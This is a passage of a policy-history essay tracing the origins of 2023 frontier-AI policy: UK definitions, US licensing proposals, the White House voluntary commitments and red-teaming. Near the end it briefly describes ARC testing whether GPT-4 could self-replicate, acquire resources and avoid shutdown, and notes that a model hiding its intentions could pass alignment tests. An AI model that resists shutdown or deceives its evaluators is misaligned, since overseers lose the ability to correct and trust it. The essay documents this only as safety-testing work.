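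GovAI's ideas could have reached officials earlier by other routes. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Anderljung for its podcast, he spent much of 2022 on loan to the Cabinet Office, advising on the British approach to regulating AI. But ministers chose that year to regulate only uses of AI, and they had not changed that policy by March 2023. If Anderljung pressed for something like frontier regulation in 2022, he did not get it. His access may have mattered more after ChatGPT, when officials who already knew him needed ideas quickly, though this is only a reasonable guess.

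Little depended on the definition. It described what a research team would study and imposed no legal duty on any company. If the official had not found GovAI's sentence, they would presumably have written another, and the taskforce would have done the same work.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the second British definition

The UK government dropped GovAI's definition within three weeks. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 25 September, defines frontier AI by capability alone, as general-purpose models that can do many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government said it had built on existing definitions by "various civil society and corporate actors", but didn't name any.

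One of the corporate definitions came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 as an industry body for the safe and responsible development of frontier models. The companies defined these as very large models whose abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The British definition of 25 September shares most of this wording, but the match is not exact, whereas the match with the blog was. Officials most likely adapted the companies' text or a later text based on it.

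They made at least one important change. Read literally, the Forum's definition covers only models better than any existing model, whereas "match or exceed" also includes the best models already on the market.

Officials gave no reason for dropping the reference to danger. They may have done so because capability is easier to measure, or because companies would rather attend a summit about advanced products than one about dangerous products. Stilgoe's complaint fits the second definition better than the first. By the time he made it, in October, the government had replaced a think tank's wording with wording close to the industry's.

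The summit's planners reintroduced danger as a criterion when they set the meeting's scope, which included some narrow models with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. "Frontier AI Regulation" had deliberately left such models out. So even where the British government adopted the word "frontier", it did not adopt the paper's view of what to regulate.

The origin of the Forum's name is less clear. Ritchie and colleagues present the Forum and the renamed taskforce as signs that the notion of frontier AI had proved useful and caught on. That may be right, but the Forum appeared only twenty days after the paper, and four large companies would probably have needed longer to agree on a joint body. Three of the companies employed people who co-wrote the paper, and Clark, from the fourth, had commented on it. The name very likely came from this shared circle, but the dates don't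 establish whether the researchers or the companies used it first.

The word "frontier" also suited the companies. Nerlich compares it to the duck-rabbit drawing because it can suggest either pioneering work or existential risk. A company can be proud of making a frontier model, but it would hardly have joined a forum whose name described its models as dangerous.

### Citations in testimony and official documents

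GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) calls the July paper "among the earliest and most thorough" cases for regulating frontier AI, a more modest claim than having started the discussion. As evidence of the paper's reach, GovAI points to citations in testimony to both houses of Congress and in an international scientific report on AI safety.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, cited the paper in testimony he submitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee for a hearing on 25 July. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, cited it in House testimony in December. GovAI does not say what either witness cited it for, which matters because a witness who urged Congress to adopt the paper's proposals would have done much more for it than one who borrowed a definition.

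Bengio testified more than two months after Altman called for licences and four days after the White House announced the company commitments, so his testimony could not have prompted either. Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework six weeks after he testified. Both sat on the committee that received his testimony, so they or their staff could have come across the paper through it. Hammond testified after Biden had signed the executive order, too late to affect the reporting rule.

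Two of GovAI's three examples are also connected through Bengio. He chaired the international report, whose interim version came out in 2024, so both citations may reflect his good opinion of the paper.

British officials did not cite the paper in their main publications for the summit. The 279 notes in the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (October 2023) include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a chapter by Dafoe, several works by Korinek and Bengio's Senate testimony, but not the July paper. The July paper is also absent from the 189 references in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which the Government Office for Science prepared with advice from more than 50 experts. Those experts included three of the paper's authors (Avin, Korinek and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind) as well as Stilgoe.

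These omissions count for less because both documents deal mainly with what AI models can do and what might go wrong, so their writers had less need of a paper on licences and reporting. Citations are also a poor guide to influence here, since the government used the definition of 7 September, the clearest borrowing from GovAI in the whole episode, without a citation.

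## Congress in 2023: licensing proposals and Schumer's framework

The British taskforce's definition of frontier AI can be traced to GovAI through a copied sentence. There is no such textual link for the licensing proposals in Congress. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who made the best-known one, seem to have written it in their own words. The evidence of influence is therefore mainly dates, features that different proposals share, and hearing transcripts that show who raised an idea first.

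### Licensing proposals in order of date

- 17 April 2023: Luke Muehlhauser, the senior programme officer for AI policy at Open Philanthropy, publishes *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). He suggests one licence for assembling large clusters of advanced chips and another for developing frontier models.
- 19 April: Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, e-mails a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He tells them that he has shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. The e-mail became public through a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.
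- 16 May: Sam Altman recommends licences to a Senate subcommittee.
- Soon afterwards: Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoes Altman, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024).
- June: Jack Clark of Anthropic tweets that he opposes licensing.
- 22 June: The head of CSET tells a House committee that the country may need a body to license AI software. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, asks the same committee to require reports on very large training runs, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing records.
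- 25 July: Blumenthal names a licensing regime among the ideas on which the two parties are coming together, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of a later Senate hearing.
- 8 September: Blumenthal and Hawley announce their framework, a date that Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) confirms.
- 6 December: The head of a Californian research institute asks senators for a federal office with the power to license frontier development.

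Alstott's e-mail shows that a detailed licensing plan had probably reached Congress by 19 April, almost four weeks before Altman asked for licences. The figure of 40 staffers is Alstott's own, and RAND's confirmation of the e-mail's contents does not establish that the figure is true. He had some reason to make his plan look well received, but the people he was writing to had their own contacts in Washington and might have noticed an exaggeration.

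Neither man claimed to have started the idea. Muehlhauser wrote that none of his twelve ideas was original to him, and that experts had begun drafting the details of most of them. He said he was publishing them because many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. This is roughly what Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

### How a three-stage licence would work

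An unsigned, undated document, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, is far more detailed than Muehlhauser's list. It divides the life of a powerful model into three stages, with a licence for each.

1. Hardware. The government would track the chips that companies use to train powerful models. Anyone who gathered a "critical mass" of them, such as more than 1,000, would need a licence. The owner would have to show adequate cybersecurity and agree to report any large training run.
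2. Creation. A developer would need a licence for a training run above a set size, such as 10^27 "bit operations". The writer put this just beyond the largest runs of the time, at a cost of more than $10 million. To get the licence, the developer would have to use methods that made it less likely that the model would design biological weapons, reveal nuclear secrets or escape like a computer worm.
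3. Proliferation. Independent evaluators would examine the finished model, and the developer would need another licence to release it. The requirements would be lighter for a company that let people use a model only through a website. They would be stricter for one that published the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, because others could then modify the model permanently.

Each licence covers a gap in the others. Anyone can upload a model anonymously, so a rule about release is hard to enforce unless the government already knows who is training powerful models. To know that, it has to know who owns the chips. A determined developer might still evade the chip and training licences by training a model in segments, each below the limits, but the release licence would apply to the result. The writer suggested a simple trigger for the release licence, such as more than 100 billion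 parameters, a threshold that a few dozen models exceeded at the time.

The writer conceded that once a model's parameters are public, one person can adapt it to a new purpose with little computing power, and that no licensing rule could prevent this in practice. The government would therefore have to catch a dangerous model before its first release.

The writer wanted new laws with criminal penalties, but also listed powers that the government already had and could use without waiting for Congress. One came from a statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, so the document may be a forerunner of the reporting rule in the executive order.

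### Whether Alstott wrote the licence document

Alstott is the most likely author, but this is an inference. Politico quotes the plan he described in April, under which licences would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. The same phrase appears in the licence document, in a passage that compares AI oversight to the control of nuclear weapons. Alstott had asked the recipients of his e-mail to keep the proposal and his name off the public internet, which would explain why the document is unsigned.

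The dates also fit. The document cites the British white paper of 29 March as new policy and links to a research paper from April 2023. Its writer says that AI developers are calling for government oversight but does not mention Altman's Senate appearance, which would have been the obvious example after 16 May.

None of this is conclusive. The match is only three words long, and "proliferation" is a common word among people who work on weapons. A colleague could have written the document, or it could be a different draft from the one Alstott sent, which RAND described as not yet final.

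Whoever wrote the document had probably talked to Muehlhauser or to the same people he had. Both texts would require a licence to "bring together" a large number of chips, and the stated reason in both is that developers could otherwise get around the rules with "undeclared" hardware. Both would then require a licence for the training itself. If the document is Alstott's, the two proposals surfaced within two days of each other, and it would be a mistake to count them as independent sources.

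That shared source seems to be Washington and Open Philanthropy more than Oxford. Politico describes Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, part of a movement that applies data and calculation to philanthropy, and reports that he had worked in the Biden White House. It mentions no post at FHI or GovAI. Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's employer, funded both centres, but that does not show that either man worked at Oxford.

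### Altman's testimony on 16 May

The U.S. Senate's official record of the hearing shows how the idea of a licensing agency developed over the session. In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" a mixture of licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability, but he did not mention an agency.

The agency came up when Senator Durbin asked which part of the government could respond to AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, replied that the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation. Senator Graham then returned to a comparison with the atom bomb from Hawley's opening remarks. He said that people can't just build a nuclear power plant, because a commission governs how plants are built and licensed, and he asked Altman whether AI tools should be licensed too. Altman said yes, and that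 OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences, and Altman agreed.

It was only later, when Senator Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, that Altman said he would form a new agency to license work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw the licence. Brookings quotes this answer as the most headline-grabbing moment in the industry's shift to supporting regulation. All its main elements had already come up: Altman had suggested licences, Marcus the agency, and Graham the power to revoke. Pillsbury wrote that the senators' positions echoed Altman's, which is fair on licences but gets the order wrong for the agency.

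At least one senator clearly got the idea from the witnesses. Mazie Hirono noted that two of them wanted a licensing scheme and said she could not imagine one that would cover something so vast. Altman answered that he wanted licences for what might come with artificial general intelligence (systems about as capable as people across most mental work), not for what models could do in 2023.

Senator Ossoff pressed Altman on which models a law should cover. Altman said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, though it would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did not want to slow down small companies, independent researchers or open-source projects.

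Altman's position on open-source projects was far from that of the licence document's writer, who regarded the publication of a powerful model as the hardest danger to undo. Altman also mentioned chips as a source of American leverage over other countries but said nothing about licensing them. If he had been working from the plan that Alstott gave to congressional staff, one would expect more of it to appear in what he said.

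Without Altman, licensing would probably still have come up, because Marcus was also at the hearing and wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration, with developers making a case for safety "in order to get that license". It would have attracted much less attention, though, because a critic's call for regulation is not newsworthy. Durbin called the hearing historic because he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Altman's main contribution was probably to make licensing respectable, which almost nobody else in the room could have done.

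### The case for company leaders

Altman had worried publicly about AI long before 2023. At the hearing, Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman wrote this in the first of two blog posts he published in early 2015, several months before he co-founded OpenAI. He also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in that post. In the second, he called for governments to regulate the technology and thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser.

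The posts therefore give some support to two rival accounts. A future company leader wanted regulation eight years before the hearing, so he did not need Alstott or GovAI to suggest it. But he had also read a book on the subject by Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and had taken comments from the man who would publish the licensing list of April 2023. These facts do not make him Oxford-linked. It is harder to tell whether he got his views from Bostrom's book, because people often recommend books that they already agree with.

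By 2023 Altman also employed people with closer ties to Oxford, including Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, two of the July paper's main writers. Helping him prepare for the Senate would have been an ordinary part of their jobs. But the paper was more tentative about licences than he was, so he was not simply repeating its conclusions.

Other companies disagreed with him. Christina Montgomery of IBM said at the same hearing that she did not think a new agency was needed. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, much as the British government did at the time. When Graham pressed her about licences, she conceded that some tools might need them. Jack Clark objected in a June tweet, quoted by Politico, that a licensing regime "looks like picking winners".

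Anthropic's position was less hostile to licensing than Clark's tweet suggests. In his opening statement on 25 July, Amodei asked for a testing and auditing regime and did not mention licences. But according to Hendrix's transcript, he said that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, with government security experts among the testers. A rule that bars a company from selling a model until it passes such tests is close to a licensing requirement. The dispute may have been partly about the word "licence" and partly about whether a regulator should judge the company or the model.

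That leaves OpenAI and Microsoft as the companies that asked for licences. They were hardly independent of each other, since Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Critics suspected both of wanting to shut out competitors. Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and ran one of the largest federal licensing programmes. In his experience, broadcasting licences came to protect the businesses that held them rather than the public. He also doubted that AI licences would work, because free open-source models would make "pirate AI" as easy as pirate radio. The commission's staff had to hunt for pirate stations, one of which was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler still agreed with Altman that AI needed safety standards and a new agency, and called this two-thirds of the right idea.

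His objection is stronger against Altman's version than against the three-stage licence, which would at least cover the first release of a powerful open-source model. It is also weak evidence of where the idea came from, because a company can profit from a proposal that someone else invented.

By September 2025, at least, Hawley and Blumenthal's interest in federal control of AI did not depend on Altman's. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI, according to Fortune (2025). The two senators still went ahead that September with their bill for federal evaluations, which would test for the risk of weaponisation and of losing control of a system, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

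### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In his opening statement at the May hearing, Blumenthal said he wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also wanted labels like those on food, liability for harm and bans on a few extreme uses. He did not mention licences or an agency. He quoted Altman's line about the threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs, because unemployment was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare".

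By 25 July he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". He still worried about jobs, but he spoke of machines that resist being turned off and of pandemic-grade viruses. His emphasis had changed in ten weeks. Altman, Graham and Marcus may have influenced him at the first hearing, as may the written testimony for the July hearing, which he said reinforced people's nightmares. His staff and constituents may also have influenced him.

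*Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from the senator's office, presents the framework as following hearings with "industry and academic leaders" and names Altman, Amodei and Smith, although Smith had not yet testified. After the May hearing, Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The remark is reasonable evidence that the testimony impressed him, but a senator who wants to regulate an industry also has a good reason to advertise that its leaders agree with him.

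If the senators had worked from one of the earlier proposals, the text of their framework should contain some of that proposal's peculiarities.

| Proposal | What would need a licence | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 17 April | Large chip clusters; development of frontier models | No figure for either licence |
| Licence document, probably April | Large chip clusters; large training runs; release of powerful models | More than 1,000 chips; 10^27 bit operations; perhaps 100 billion parameters |
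| Altman, 16 May | Development and release of the most capable models | Preferably dangerous abilities, otherwise computing power; no figure |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 8 September | Sophisticated general-purpose models; models for high-risk uses | GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples; no figure |

The framework contains no licence for chips, no compute threshold and no separate licence for release. If Blumenthal's staff were among the 40 who received Alstott's proposal, little of its design appears in the framework. The framework is closer to what Altman said, but only in the general sense that both would license the developers of the most capable models. It came out two months after the July paper but does not use the term "frontier", which is slight evidence that the senators were not working from that paper either.

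Some features look like the senators' own. Under the text published by Senator Blumenthal's office, staff of the new oversight body would face strong conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the industry from capturing its regulator. No other proposal in the table includes such a rule. State attorneys general might share enforcement power. The licence for high-risk uses such as facial recognition would apply to models far too small to concern people worried about catastrophe.

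Only a small part of the framework concerns frontier models. Its five headings cover licensing, legal liability, national security, transparency and protection of consumers and children. Half of the licensing section deals with models like GPT-4, and the national-security section would restrict the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and some other countries. Much of the rest is about sexual deepfakes, elections, privacy and notices telling people they are dealing with a machine. Liability and access for researchers were already on Blumenthal's list on 16 May. The simplest reading is that he and Hawley added a licence to a consumer-protection programme they would have pursued anyway.

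Hawley's other statements support this reading. His priorities in July were workers, children, consumers and national security, and he called a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI "the true nightmare". Axios reports that his five principles from June focused on guardrails for companies. It seems unlikely that Hawley took up licences as a favour to OpenAI, although critics such as Wheeler would say that he was helping the company unintentionally.

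The senators' offices have said little about who drafted what. Politico asked Blumenthal's office whether a technology fellow there, paid by the Horizon Institute, was helping develop his licensing plans. A spokesperson would not say, and replied that the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy". Senator Martin Heinrich's office also said that the senator made the decisions. Almost any Senate office would give these answers, whoever had written the first draft, so they are weak evidence either way. A dated draft or an e-mail between staffers could settle the matter, but neither has become public.

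Four days after the framework was announced, the subcommittee held a hearing on it with Brad Smith of Microsoft, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia and a law professor. Blumenthal told them that "there will be regulation" and that the only question was how soon and what kind, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, but Congress never enacted the proposed licence.

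### Earlier bills and Schumer's framework

Some members of Congress wanted a new regulator before they heard from Altman or Alstott. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced a bill in 2022 to create a federal commission to oversee digital platforms. In January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for an agency dedicated to AI. At the May hearing Senator Booker pointed out that Bennet and Senator Welch had a bill in this area.

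These proposals are the best evidence that Congress contributed ideas of its own. The motive behind them was clear at the hearing, where Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons and Booker all said that Congress had failed on social media and should not repeat the mistake. That lesson did not come from Oxford or from fears about superintelligence, and it led to a different kind of rule. A commission for digital platforms would mostly deal with products that people already use, whereas a frontier licence is meant to stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Congress can take credit for the idea of a regulator, but less for the idea that the regulator should license the training of models.

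Senate Majority Leader Schumer contributed least to licensing, although he had the most power over the Senate's agenda. He announced in April that he was working on a framework for AI, so his interest predated Altman's testimony. In June he presented the framework as SAFE, for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. None of those headings is specific to frontier models. The Lowdown Blog (2023) reports that he promised prompt legislation, but complains that government leaders' proposals tended to be broad ideas and requests for further study.

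Schumer and three colleagues, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, then held nine AI Insight Forums in late 2023, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*. The eighth, on 6 December, was about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, asked for a federal office with the power to license frontier development (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Until that office existed, he suggested, companies could test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the new American AI Safety Institute, which might have the power to stop the most dangerous projects.

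Bourgon spoke five weeks after Biden signed the executive order, so he cannot have influenced it. The forums also did not produce a licensing bill. Schumer's group left most of the legislative drafting to the committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. In Kingdon's terms, Schumer was a visible participant rather than a hidden specialist.

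Alstott's influence is easier to see elsewhere in the Senate. In September 2023 he testified to a Homeland Security subcommittee about the risks of advanced AI, particularly in biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that this and other testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following April, Romney and three colleagues published a framework for oversight of frontier models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes the framework as the product of several months' work. The findings of a later Senate bill cite a September 2023 hearing of a Homeland Security subcommittee, almost certainly the one at which Alstott spoke. This sequence of testimony, a senator's reaction and a written citation is stronger evidence than anyone can show for Alstott's influence on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

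Licences have since reappeared in Congress in a milder form. Roll Call (2026) reports that a draft House bill of June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors to check their safety work twice a year. The auditors, not the developers, would need a federal licence. A developer that ignored the audit rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

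## Company commitments at the White House and testing for dangerous capabilities

While the Senate was still discussing licences, the White House got Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make eight voluntary commitments, which they announced on 21 July 2023. The case that company leaders were a source of the agenda is strongest here, because the commitments needed the companies' consent. But the companies could have agreed to commitments that someone else thought of.

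### What the seven companies promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies agreed to:

1. test major new models by "red-teaming", in which people attack or misuse a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and use outside experts for some of the work;
2. share information about risks and safety practices with one another and with governments;
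3. protect the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

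The companies promised that their testing would give significant attention to whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to get, helped with cyberattacks, could use tools or control physical systems, could copy itself, or was biased.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. Read literally, they did not require a company to test its next model if it was less powerful than GPT-4. Eight more companies signed in September, and officials changed the comparison for them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the promises to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Without that change, a smaller company could have signed while committing to very little.

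The largest gap in the commitments was that they did not say what should happen after a test. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on GovAI's blog, pointed out that the companies had not said how the results would affect their decisions to release a model. The companies also had not said how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights, an issue on which Meta disagreed with most of the others. So a company could find a dangerous ability, report it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

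### How the text came about

There is little evidence on drafting, and most of it comes from officials. On the evening of 3 May 2023, a senior official briefed reporters about the next day's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), leading companies had already agreed to let thousands of people test their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention, that August. The White House readout of the meeting mentions no wider set of commitments. It lists the main topics as openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them, and security against attackers, all of which were later included in the July text.

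Ben Buchanan, who became President Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, gave the most direct account in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). He recalled that Biden and Harris had brought in the chief executives to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, that officials "then worked with them on those commitments", and that the companies came back in July with the result. Buchanan already had a White House post in May, so he was well placed to know. But "worked with them" doesn't establish whether officials or the companies wrote the first draft.

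Work on the commitments was under way by 20 June, when a White House announcement quoted by MeriTalk mentioned "securing commitments from leading AI companies". Biden met eight outside experts in San Francisco that day, including Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial recognition, and the head of a children's media charity. None of the eight represented GovAI or FHI. Officials also consulted other governments, including those of Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The commitments' text probably changed until quite late, since it names Claude 2, which Anthropic released only on 11 July.

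Officials have said little about who wanted which commitment. In August the Associated Press asked Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, whether any of the commitments had been harder to get. She answered, in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), that the market limits how far companies can go, but she did not identify any disputed promise. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed, the deputy chief of staff, with leading the effort that produced the commitments. Common Sense Media was announcing that it had hired him, so it had a reason to be generous. Even if Reed deserves the credit for leading a government-wide effort, he may not have written the paragraph on model weights.

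The government seems to have initiated the package. People familiar with the plans said the companies were acting at the White House's request, according to Gulf News. Anderljung and Korinek, both of GovAI, later wrote that the administration had invited the companies and "had them voluntarily commit". They did not mention any role for researchers, which is slight evidence that GovAI did not play a large one.

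Some of the wording, on the other hand, looks like the result of comments from the companies. The promise to mark AI-generated sound does not cover the default voices of AI assistants. The companies would publish results about dangerous abilities only as far as this was "responsible". A note on cyberattack abilities says that they can also be useful for defence and might belong in a product. These exceptions are sensible enough, but a product lawyer would have been more likely than a White House official to think of the one for assistants' voices.

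Officials probably drafted most of the text and the companies amended it. The White House did something similar in August 2026, when it invited companies to review a draft plan for voluntary checks on new models, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). But that was a different administration, and no draft from 2023 has become public.

Officials had little to bargain with beyond a ceremony with the president and the threat of legislation. Buchanan said in *International AI Policy* (2024), a talk at the Washington think tank CSIS, that the government had "very little control over what companies put out". Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) judged the commitments much weaker than several bills then before Congress and warned that they could become an excuse to delay tougher laws.

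### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI had done much of what the first promise describes before the White House asked for it. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, it began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and disinformation. OpenAI described their work in a "system card", a report on the model's risks that it published with GPT-4 in March 2023.

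One of the outside groups was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire money or other resources, and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at these tasks. ARC could not train the model further for the tasks and did not have the final version, so the negative result was weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

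The practice was older than GPT-4. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse. Meanwhile, it gave access to outside researchers, including a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California, which studied whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already did red-teaming, and *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* said that companies might already be following most of the commitments.

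### "Model evaluation for extreme risks"

The best-known research proposal for such tests is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors published on 24 May 2023. They wanted developers to test whether a powerful model has abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths ("dangerous capability evaluations"), and whether it would tend to use them that way ("alignment evaluations"). A model that hides its intentions could pass an alignment evaluation, so it is safer to test its capabilities as well.

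Shevlane and his co-authors went further than the companies' July commitments. They wanted test results to guide decisions about whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how to secure it. They also recommended that governments require outside audits and make clear that nobody should release a model that posed extreme risks.

Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked at AI companies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Two were at GovAI, and the rest were at universities and nonprofits, including Christiano of ARC. But at least five of the 21 had worked at FHI or GovAI: Shevlane, Allan Dafoe of DeepMind, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, who were still at GovAI.

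The paper came out more than two months after GPT-4, so it cannot have prompted ARC's test. The test more likely influenced the paper, since Christiano co-wrote the paper. Policy demands for testing also came earlier. Luke Muehlhauser's list of 17 April included safety tests with some independent auditors, along with security requirements and an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety. Altman asked senators for testing eight days before the paper appeared.

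The paper could still have influenced the text of the July commitments. One way to check is to compare the commitments' list of things to test for with the nine dangerous capabilities named in the paper and the headings in the GPT-4 system card.

| Item in the July commitments | GPT-4 system card, March | Shevlane and co-authors, May |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes |
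| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with other systems and use of tools | Yes | No separate item |
| Self-replication | Yes, in ARC's test | Yes, as "self-proliferation" |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |
| *Left out:* deception, persuasion, political strategy | Partly covered | Yes |

The July list is closer to OpenAI's practice than to the paper. The items on weapons, cyberattacks and bias are weak evidence of the list's origin, because officials cared about those risks anyway. On the day of the announcement, the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, named biosecurity, cyberattacks and discrimination among his main worries, according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). The items on tools and self-replication, both of which are in the system card, are stronger evidence because they were not standard concerns in Washington.

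This is not proof. The July text also refers twice to "dangerous" capabilities, a word the paper uses often, and an official could have taken the idea of self-replication from the paper, from ARC or from a company employee. Both OpenAI and DeepMind had staff who knew all of this work, so the companies could have supplied ideas from the paper as well as from their own tests.

### The sources of the other promises

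The other promises have more varied histories, and company practice explains only some of them.

| Promise | What existed before July 2023 | Most likely main source |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI's tests of GPT-2 and GPT-4; Muehlhauser's list; the May paper | Company practice |
| Sharing information | Muehlhauser's proposed antitrust exemption; few formal arrangements | Research proposal |
| Protecting weights | Ordinary trade secrecy; Muehlhauser's list; officials' warnings about theft | Government demand that suited the companies |
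| Rewards for finding flaws | Software "bug bounties", including OpenAI's from April 2023 | Company practice |
| Marking AI content | Plans that Google and Microsoft announced in May; pressure from officials | Government demand |
| Public reports | "Model cards" from 2019 onwards | Research proposal that companies had adopted |
| Research on social risks | Company research teams; the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Government demand |
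| Useful applications | Ordinary business | Company practice |

The government's clearest demand was that companies mark AI content. FedScoop reports that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, urged companies in April to consider watermarks, and Zients told Axios that the White House wanted them in place. But Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies' detailed commitment covers sound and images but not writing, which is much harder to watermark. They could not tell whether technical or political obstacles explained the omission.

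The government also had its own reasons to worry about model weights. The head of the National Security Agency had warned that rivals such as China might try to steal leading models, and Neuberger said the government had briefed companies on the threat. Companies hardly needed persuading to protect their main asset, but they did not necessarily protect it well. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on their public conduct. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not describe in public.

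Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that public reports were "a big idea that came out of civil society", which is only partly right. Google researchers did most of the work on the 2019 paper that introduced model cards, though two of them, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, later lost their jobs at Google and became prominent critics of the industry. The paper had nothing to do with Oxford or with catastrophic risk.

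The companies' main contribution to the testing promise was showing that outside testing was possible. OpenAI would probably have kept testing its models without the White House, but the White House got six other companies to promise publicly to do the same. Biden's executive order later turned part of that promise into a duty to report test results.

### Two objections to crediting the companies

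There is some evidence for crediting Oxford, because the companies may have learned red-teaming from staff who had trained there. In February 2018 Oxford's FHI and several partners published a report on the malicious use of AI that recommended red-teaming. One of its two lead authors, Miles Brundage, moved from FHI to OpenAI that year. In 2020 he led a second report, with authors from many institutions, which urged AI developers to run red-team exercises and to pay people who found safety problems. He was still working on policy at OpenAI when it tested GPT-4.

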